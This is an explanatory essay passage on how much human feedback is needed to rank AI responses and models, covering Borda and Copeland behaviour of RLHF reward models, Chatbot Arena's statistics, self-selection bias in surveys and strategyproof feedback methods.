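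They compared two methods. The simple one adjusted the observed spread of answers towards the typical spread across all questions. The other, a neural network, learned from other questions how each person's answers related to the group's.

| Scale | People the network needed to match 18 with the simple method |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | about 17 |
| 5 points | about 10 (44% fewer) |
| 11 points | about 8 (54% fewer) |

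A precise score is more useful when we know how the person usually scores. A −1 from someone who usually gives −4 suggests that others will be fairly positive, but we can't tell this from a plain "no". The simple method doesn't use this information, because it only counts how many people answered at or below each point on the scale.

Each saving is between two methods used on the same scale, so the savings don't show that a 5-point survey needs half as many people as a yes-or-no survey. Kagrecha and colleagues created the shorter scales by grouping the 11-point answers, and people might answer differently if they saw only two or five options.

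To train the network, extra people must also answer a set of the questions. For a project with 10,000 questions on a 5-point scale, the researchers estimate that the simple method would need 200,000 answers and the network 160,000, including those for training. This 20% saving assumes that the network needs 29% fewer people, as they found when the goal was to predict which side people would favour. Several developers of language models already collect graded comparisons, but they reduce them to two or three categories before training, which discards most of the information that made the network's savings possible.

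## How much feedback do AI training and public model rankings need?

Developers who train a language model on human feedback may have hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but very few for any one question. In RLHF, they use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which can score any response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour.

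How much feedback is enough depends on what the reward model estimates. If each response can have any score, the usual Bradley–Terry fit estimates a Borda ranking.

### Why the fit follows Borda

The fitted scores follow Borda's order because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted share equals its average actual share. A short calculation shows why these averages match. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, r(y) the score of y, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). As r(y) increases, the loss on the pair y, z changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these rates average to zero over all of y's opponents.

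*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the Borda result for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of the two averages to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on rating chess players in the 1920s.

The result can go against a clear majority. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fit |
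|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its contests and is the favourite of 60 people, but B has the higher Borda score, at (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 compared with 0.6 for A. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

More comparisons make this result more certain. The fit ranks B above A about 97% of the time with 100 comparisons of each pair, and 99.9% of the time with 300.

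Training the language model on these scores then magnifies the lead. In the ideal case Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model produces a response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(t × r), where r is the response's score and t is the strength of the training. If the model originally produced A, B and C equally often, after training it produces B 51% of the time when t = 1 and 96% of the time when t = 10.

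B may be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Borda's defenders think the rule is meant to find such compromises. Critics reply that it favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 21 of the 60 people who favour A falsely rank B last, A comes first.

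### Majority labels

Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair means ranking by the Copeland rule instead of Borda. Copeland puts A first here if each of those choices matches the population's majority.

In practice, the verdict comes from a handful of people and often differs from the majority view in the population. Suppose the same comparisons come up many times, each with a new random group of raters. With three raters, the majority prefers A to B 65% of the time, and the Borda scores are 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B. With five raters, the scores are 0.68 for A and 0.66 for B. Adding two raters changes the winner from B to A, although a developer might add them only to reduce noise.

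Perfectly consistent verdicts also make scores grow without limit unless developers penalise large values. If A always beats B, a larger gap between their scores always fits the data better. An and colleagues include such a penalty in their smooth version of the Copeland rule for the same reason.

### Which responses people see

Borda scores depend on how often each response appears in the pool, so B comes first in this example only if C appears more than half as often as A and B each do. If C is a poor response that the language model rarely produces, A comes first, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

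Near-duplicates can have the same effect, as in the earlier pool with eight paraphrases of B, and they are harder to remove before training than exact copies.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Near-duplicates then split one weight between them, so adding another barely changes the other scores. But someone must still decide which responses count as close. People may care about the difference between a short answer and a long one even when both make the same recommendation.

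### When everyone agrees and the model does not

Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has judged, so they calculate scores from features of the text instead of learning a separate score for each response. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets the weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a model can reverse a unanimous preference. A smaller version of the paper's example has four responses and two features. The last two columns show how much each group likes each response.

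| Response | Detail | Warmth | 60 people (weights 1 and 4) | 40 people (weights −1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All 100 people prefer D to C. The 60 like its extra warmth, and the 40 like that it is less detailed. If everyone compares every pair, the best-fitting weights are about 0.19 for detail and 0.13 for warmth, which put D about 0.001 below C. Most comparisons involve large differences in detail, and in those the 60 outvote the 40, so the fit gives detail a positive weight. The tiny difference between C and D has almost no influence on the loss.

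More data would not help, since the example already includes everyone's opinion on every pair. Ge and colleagues proved that when the scores must be weighted sums, any rule that uses only majority verdicts can also reverse a unanimous preference. They designed a version of Copeland that avoids this by choosing only among rankings consistent with unanimous preferences.

This kind of failure may be rare in practice, because people seldom agree unanimously and developers often train the features along with the weights, a step the simple version leaves out. But every standard voting rule passes the same test when it can rank the states freely, so the failure comes from having to score responses through shared features.

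A reward model with more features can distinguish more responses, but it still can't fit majority preferences that form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of such a cycle among three responses, with a two-thirds majority in each comparison. A model with too few features can't distinguish two of the responses, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that distinguishes all three still can't fit the data, because each two-thirds majority requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. In the paper's tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

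### The case for one shared score

Despite these problems, a shared score makes training possible with a realistic amount of feedback. The formula for random pairs gives about 6,000 comparisons to estimate the Borda scores of ten responses to within 0.05. At that rate, 200,000 comparisons would cover 33 prompts and provide no information about new prompts. A reward model trained on all the comparisons can learn that people generally prefer correct, clear answers and apply this to new prompts and responses.

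A single score is also much less controversial where people largely agree, and Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on such tasks. The example with A, B and C shows why agreement helps. Suppose a share q of people rank the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A then has a Borda score of q and B has 1 − q/2, so A comes first under both Borda and majority rule when q is above two-thirds. The two rules disagree only when q is between one-half and two-thirds.

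That defence is stronger for a question about arithmetic than for one about abortion. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the grant. If the feedback doesn't record who gave it, the reward model can't separate the two groups' preferences.

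Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Wide ranges showed where the two goals conflicted. Favouring responses that scored well even at the low end of their range made the model much less likely to prefer a harmful answer when a prompt was manipulative.

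### What real projects collect

The feedback in public datasets is far from a complete set of rankings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants talked to language models about subjects they chose, saw responses from up to four models at the start of each conversation, and rated the responses they received. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

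In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on them through Polis. Anthropic used the results to write a list of principles and trained a model to follow them.

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present a larger collection that covers five countries. They designed it to include responses that express different values.

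| Collection | People | Answers per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | about 46 ratings | 68,371 ratings |
| Collective Constitutional AI | about 1,000 | a few dozen votes | 38,252 votes |
| Zhang and colleagues | over 3,000 | about 60 comparisons | nearly 200,000 comparisons |

PRISM has enough data to rank the 21 models roughly. Estimating all their Borda scores to within 0.05 takes about 14,000 separate random pairs. When rankings are close to random, a comparison of four responses is worth about 3.6 pairs, which would make the 8,011 opening turns worth up to 29,000 pairs. The effective number is somewhat lower because people had about five conversations each, and one person's conversations aren't independent. An error of 0.05 is small enough to separate good models from poor ones, but too large to order all 21 reliably.

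The same data cannot rank the responses to a particular prompt, because participants wrote their own prompts and usually only one person judged the answers to each. The data also can't support rankings for most countries. The 75 countries average 20 people each, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points on an evenly split question. The United Kingdom and the United States are exceptions, because PRISM includes larger, census-representative samples for both.

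Participants in the Anthropic project submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per statement if spread evenly. With 34 votes, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points for a statement that divides people equally. Moderators removed some statements, so the rest received more votes on average. This many votes can separate popular statements from unpopular ones, but can't reliably rank a statement with 85% support above one with 80%.

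The project also had to choose a voting rule. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and Anthropic favoured statements with support in both. Each statement's score is the share who agree in one group multiplied by the share who agree in the other. Suppose the groups are equal in size. Statement X is supported by 95% of one group and 35% of the other, and statement Y by 60% of each. X has more supporters overall, at 65% to 60%, but Y has the higher score, at 0.36 to 0.33. More votes would make both rankings more precise, but X would still lead on overall support and Y on the score.

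The dataset by Zhang and colleagues includes more than 2,500 prompts that at least ten people judged. If 80% of a population prefers one of two responses, most of a group of ten randomly chosen people will also prefer it 97% of the time. If only 60% of the population prefers it, that falls to 63%. Ten answers per prompt are therefore enough to detect strong agreement but too few to settle close disputes.

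Some training sets are much larger. Arena (2026), a company that runs public model rankings, trained image generators on 5 million pairwise votes. A set that size can reveal small differences in general taste, but it contains few votes on any one pair of images.

### Chatbot Arena

Ranking whole models takes less feedback than ranking individual responses, because every vote on a model's answers counts towards the same score. The best-known public ranking, Chatbot Arena, works this way. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one and then learns which models wrote them (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026, its main text ranking had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). All its rankings together have more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

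The scores come from a Bradley–Terry fit and use the same scale as chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 1,527 points, seven more than the model in second place. A seven-point lead means voters would prefer the leader's answer 51% of the time. Against the tenth-placed model, 26 points behind, the leader would win only 54% of votes.

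Until July 2025, the operators calculated confidence intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the scores. They now use a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computation, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains. We can approximate the result by hand. After n votes in evenly matched contests, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 2/√n. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so the 95% interval extends about

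1.96 × 2 × 174/√n ≈ 680/√n

points on either side of the score. The table compares this with intervals that Arena has published for five leading models.

| Votes for the model | Approximation | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 12,696 | ±6.0 | ±6 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 64,260 | ±2.7 | ±4 |
| 84,375 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

The approximation gives intervals that are too narrow for the models with the most votes. One likely reason is that Arena gives less weight to pairings that appear often, so that popular models don't dominate the comparisons. This makes the pool of opponents more even but widens Arena's intervals.

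Establishing a seven-point lead with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 votes for each of the two models. A one-point lead would take about 925,000 each. Collecting more votes overall doesn't guarantee this precision at the top of the table, where new models keep appearing with few votes. In January 2026, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026) had 5 million votes and intervals of ±5 to ±9 for its leading models. The total has since nearly doubled, but the first-placed model in the table above has an interval of ±10.

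Since November 2025, Arena has also published the range of ranks each model could have. It finds this range by counting the models that are clearly higher or lower, much as Mogstad and colleagues do, but treats a difference as clear only if the two models' intervals don't overlap. The model with 4,273 votes had a score of 1,526 ± 10 and could have ranked anywhere from first to third. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a cautious way to compare two models. But each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so on average about 21 of 427 intervals would miss the true score. Confidence sets for ranks account for this by using wider intervals.

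### What the intervals leave out

The intervals measure how much the scores would vary if similar visitors cast a new set of votes, but they don't account for the choice of ranking method. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of four methods that popular rankings use. The same votes produced different results depending on the method and how the researchers applied it.

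They also don't cover changes in what people ask. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into contests between two random models, and in May it started counting those votes. The new contests included more long conversations, difficult prompts and coding questions. A model's score can therefore change because the mix of questions changed, even if the model and people's preferences stayed the same.

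Biases can persist however many votes come in. In the new contests, voters favoured the model on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. Without such a correction, extra votes only narrow the interval around a biased score. The published method doesn't group votes by person, so it may underestimate the uncertainty if some people vote many times. The voters are also self-selected, so their preferences may differ from those of other AI users.

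### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues searched a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most influenced the ranking. Removing two such votes, or 0.0035% of the set, changed which model came first.

The researchers chose those two votes because they had the most influence on the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The most influential votes tend to be upsets, such as a top model losing to a weak one. Removing one such loss raises the score of a model with 3,000 votes by about a quarter of a point, so two votes can reverse the order only if the models are within about half a point of each other. The 95% interval for a model with that many votes is about ±12 points, so models that close were already statistically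 tied.

The finding is more worrying if some votes are careless or dishonest, because confidence intervals allow for random variation but assume the votes are genuine. When two models are almost tied, one person could decide which gets the publicity of first place. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking from MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully chosen questions, was much harder to change. Reversing its top two models required removing about 3% of the judgments.

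### How the operators have responded

The ranges of possible ranks partly address this criticism, because they show near-ties that a list of places doesn't show. But Arena still gives every model a unique place, and headlines usually report that place rather than the range.

Since September 2025, the operators have also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Other filters remove votes from conversations in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to, and limit how often the same prompt can count. These filters make large-scale manipulation harder, but they can't guarantee that two models half a point apart are ranked in the right order.

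Another dispute concerned private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and keeps the best score, some of that score is luck. If 27 equally good versions each had an interval of ±10 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average.

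The operators replied that any company could submit models for testing, and that one company's decision to test more versions did not make the process unfair to others. They also said they published scores only for the version a company released. That stops a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the released version may still be the one that was luckiest in testing. In September 2025, the operators began marking the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough votes had come in after release. The luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones, so new votes correct the problem if they greatly outnumber the old votes or replace them.

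In response to demands for transparency, LMArena published its ranking code in December 2025, in a package that it says runs all its rankings. It also releases some of the votes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that anyone can therefore audit the results. Outsiders can use these releases to check the method, but not the exact order at the top. With a random tenth of the votes, the intervals are about three times as wide, too wide to confirm a seven-point lead.

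## Which errors remain however much feedback is collected?

Nobody picks Chatbot Arena's voters at random, and many online surveys also rely on whoever chooses to answer. The sample sizes so far have mostly assumed random selection and honest ballots. Under those assumptions, the only error is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If one state's supporters are keener to answer, or if people misreport their preferences, the estimate also has a *bias*, and collecting more answers in the same way doesn't reduce it. (Clustering of answers within a person is a milder problem, because asking more people fixes it.)

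Suppose a large population is evenly split between A and B. We invite people at random, and 10.3% of A's supporters answer but 9.7% of B's do. On average, A then gets 51.5% of the answers, a bias of 1.5 percentage points.

| Responses | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) | Random sample with the same error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
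| 100 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 92 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 526 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1,099 | almost zero |

Going from 1,000 responses to 100,000 only doubles the information, but the interval goes from usually containing the true value to almost certainly missing it, because its width reflects only sampling error. With 100 responses, the interval is wide enough to cover the bias, but with 100,000 it runs only from about 51.2% to 51.8%. If A's true support were 49%, the larger survey's estimate would be 50.5%, give or take 0.3 points, so the whole interval would be above 50% and A would wrongly appear to be the winner.

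### Meng's decomposition

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a survey average, however the answers were collected:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

In the formula, f is the share of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion.

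1. Give each person in the population a number R, which is 1 if they respond and 0 if not, and a number X, which is 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B.
2. The sample average is the population average of R × X divided by the population average of R, which is f.
3. Subtracting the population average of X leaves the covariance of R and X, divided by f.
4. A covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

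A random sample of n people from a large population has an average squared error of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the *effective sample size*, the number of random responses that would be equally accurate:

n_eff ≈ (f/(1 − f))/ρ².

If 100,000 of a million people respond, f is 0.1. The responses are then about as accurate as 1,100 random ones if the correlation between opinion and responding, ρ, is 0.01, and about as accurate as 44 if ρ is 0.05. Small differences in response rates produce these correlations. In an evenly split population, ρ is 0.01 when 10.3% of one side and 9.7% of the other respond, and 0.05 when the rates are 11.5% and 8.5%.

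Population size hardly mattered under random sampling, because a random draw keeps ρ at around 1/√N, where N is the population size. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as N grows. With ρ still at 0.01, 100,000 responses from a population of 100 million are only as accurate as 10 random ones. Keeping ρ fixed is a strong assumption, though, because it means that A's supporters are almost twice as likely to respond as B's in the larger population, compared with 6% more likely in the smaller one. The bias is the same in both populations if the ratio of response rates is the same.

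We can't calculate ρ from a survey alone, because everyone in the data responded, but after an election we can calculate it by comparing the survey with the result. Meng did this for a large survey of the 2016 American presidential election and found a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump's supporters. With that ρ, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the real margin is about five points.

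A large self-selected dataset can still be the better choice. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate. The records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

In early 2021, several surveys estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compares three of these surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of doses.

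| Survey | Typical responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had been vaccinated, while the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A random sample of nine people would typically be off by about as much. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, but the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and were almost certain to miss it.

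The CDC's figures may have been slightly wrong. If they were off by up to 5%, the Facebook survey's overestimate was between 14 and 20 points. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC's figure.

A bias that raises every score equally does not change the ranking, but here the bias varied from place to place. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of the 50 American states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the official ranking, and the Census survey's had 0.26. The surveys therefore put only about 65% and 63% of pairs of states in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. By May, both surveys had nearly 90% of pairs in the right order, although they still greatly overestimated the vaccination rates.

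### What weighting can repair

Pollsters correct for uneven response by giving more weight to groups that are under-represented in the sample. Suppose half the population are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 36% of non-graduates prefer A. A's true support is 48%. If graduates are three times as likely to respond, they make up 75% of the sample, and A appears to lead with 54%. Counting each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as two people restores the correct 48%. Weighting increases sampling error, because the result now depends heavily on a small number of people. Here, 1,000 weighted responses are about as precise as 750 unweighted ones.

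Weighting fails when opinion affects who responds within each group. Suppose A's supporters are also 20% more likely to respond than B's, among both graduates and non-graduates. The weighted estimate is then 52%, and A wrongly appears to lead however many people respond. *Modern Polling* gives the example of Trump's supporters. If they avoid pollsters more than demographically similar people do, demographic weights can't make up for the missing answers. The published interval may include the extra sampling error from weighting, but it doesn't include this bias.

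In the vaccine surveys, weighting helped, but recruitment probably mattered more. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education or race, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The Census survey weighted by both and was still off by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues then took one round of the Axios–Ipsos data and weighted it only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The result overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time.

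### What random invitation can repair

Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Random invitation stops enthusiasts from volunteering themselves and reaches people who would never have found the survey. It also limits how much population size can increase the error, which in Meng's formula is about ρ√N standard errors. If bias enters only when invited people decide whether to respond, N is the number invited. For Axios–Ipsos that could be as few as 2,000 people, which would make √N about 45, compared with about 16,000 for all 255 million American adults.

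But inviting people at random doesn't make them respond. Bailey (2024), in *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse*, calls the method "random contact", because the pollster controls who gets the call but not who answers. Georgetown University describes a New York Times poll that called 400,000 people to get 4,000 responses. Its margin of error of 1.5 points assumes that everyone responded. In such a poll, if 60% of respondents prefer A and we assume nothing about the other 99% of people called, true support could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%.

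A more useful question is how uneven response rates would have to be to reverse the result. If 52% of respondents prefer A to B, the population could be evenly split if A's supporters were 8% more likely to respond than B's (52/48 = 1.08). If 60% prefer A, they would have to be 50% more likely. An 8% difference is easy to believe and a 50% difference much less so, whether 1,000 people responded or a million. Meng suggests using the values of ρ from similar past surveys to judge what is plausible.

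### False ballots

Meng's formula assumes the answers are honest, but people who understand how a group will use their ballots may have a reason to lie. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal choose among four states by the Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to each voter's first through last choices. Ann's true ranking is A, B, C, D, while Ben and Cal both rank them B, A, C, D.

| Ann's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
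|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A, B, C, D | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | B |
| False: A, C, D, B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | A |

By pretending that B is the worst state, Ann gets A, although the other two both put B first.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't remove every such opportunity. Their theorem covers rules that choose one winner from ranked ballots without chance. If at least three states can win and no single person always decides the result, there is some profile in which someone can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show that such profiles are common. Ann also needs to know roughly how the others will vote, since a false ballot can backfire.

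A similar result holds when the group wants a full ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that people want the group's ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs as possible. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. With five or more states and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences. The same is true with four states if the number of voters is a multiple of four. With three states or fewer, the Kemeny rule meets all three conditions.

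How much a voter can gain by lying also depends on the rule. With ten states, a voter who lies under the Kemeny rule can, in the worst case, agree with the group's ranking on at least 35 times as many pairs as they would by voting honestly. Sorting the states by the lowest place any voter gives them reduces this to eight times, but it gives a single hostile voter a lot of power over where a state ranks.

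### One voter and a coordinated group

A single false ballot can change the winner only when the result is almost tied. If a million people vote independently and are equally likely to choose either of two leading states, one extra vote decides the result less than 0.1% of the time. The gap between the totals is typically about 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters. A coordinated group of 100 extra voters can therefore decide the result about 8% of the time, a group of 1,000 about 68% of the time, and a group of 3,000, or 0.3% of the electorate, almost always.

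Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that the same pattern holds for almost all common voting rules. Groups much smaller than √n almost never change the result, and groups much larger can almost always elect whichever state they like. Both findings assume that people vote independently and that every state has a real chance of winning. If the population clearly prefers one state, a group must be a fixed share of the electorate to overturn the result. With a million voters split 55 to 45, the group would need more than 100,000 extra votes.

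Larger samples don't dilute a group that makes up a fixed share of the population. If 21% of a population falsely ranks B last, as in the earlier RLHF example, about 21% of the ballots in a random sample of any size will be false. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the manipulated score.

A coordinated group can sway a poll much more easily when participants select themselves. In a country of 100 million, a random sample of 5,000 people will probably include nobody from a coordinated group of 1,000. If the same group joins an open online poll that attracts 4,000 other people, it casts 20% of the votes. Random invitation therefore protects against organised manipulation, as well as against the bias that arises when some people are keener to take part than others.

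### Feedback methods that resist manipulation

Using a median instead of an average is one simple defence against exaggeration. If three people want to spend 10, 20 and 60 on a park, the average is 30, and the person who wants 60 can raise it by asking for 600. The median stays at 20 as long as that person asks for at least 20.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to RLHF, first showing why averaging is vulnerable to dishonest feedback. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on warmth. With honest feedback, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as Ben likes it, their feedback on warmth cancels out and B wins. Ann then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets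 nothing. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the welfare that the best model would have produced.

Fully preventing annotators from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. With 100 annotators, that is 1%, even with unlimited data.

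Their own method gives up a little protection to avoid this loss. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. It assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. The most that an annotator can gain by lying then shrinks as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The guaranteed limit on lost welfare grows as

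√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of annotators shrinks the first term but doubles the second, unless each annotator also makes four times as many comparisons. Keeping the second term constant therefore takes eight times as much feedback in total. This is an upper limit, so the real cost may be lower.

A median also doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels. In the earlier example, the median ranks A above B because 60 of the 100 people prefer A, although A brings 60 units of welfare and B brings 200. Adding annotators brings the median closer to the average only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average.

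Fain and colleagues built on *random dictatorship*, which follows one randomly chosen person's choice and also removes the incentive to lie. In the same example, it produces 116 units of welfare on average, less than the 130 from tossing a coin between A and B. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that there is no lower limit on the fraction of the possible improvement over a coin toss that this method achieves. They also tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The loss was limited in all four datasets because no small group had very strong preferences that most people weakly opposed.

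Wojtowicz and colleagues found conditions under which ordinary RLHF gives annotators no reason to lie either. Annotators must answer consistently, the training questions must match those the model later faces, and the model must choose between responses at random, with probabilities based on their scores. On average, people then fare as well as if a random annotator had decided each question. If training instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring response, an annotator can again change which response wins by lying.
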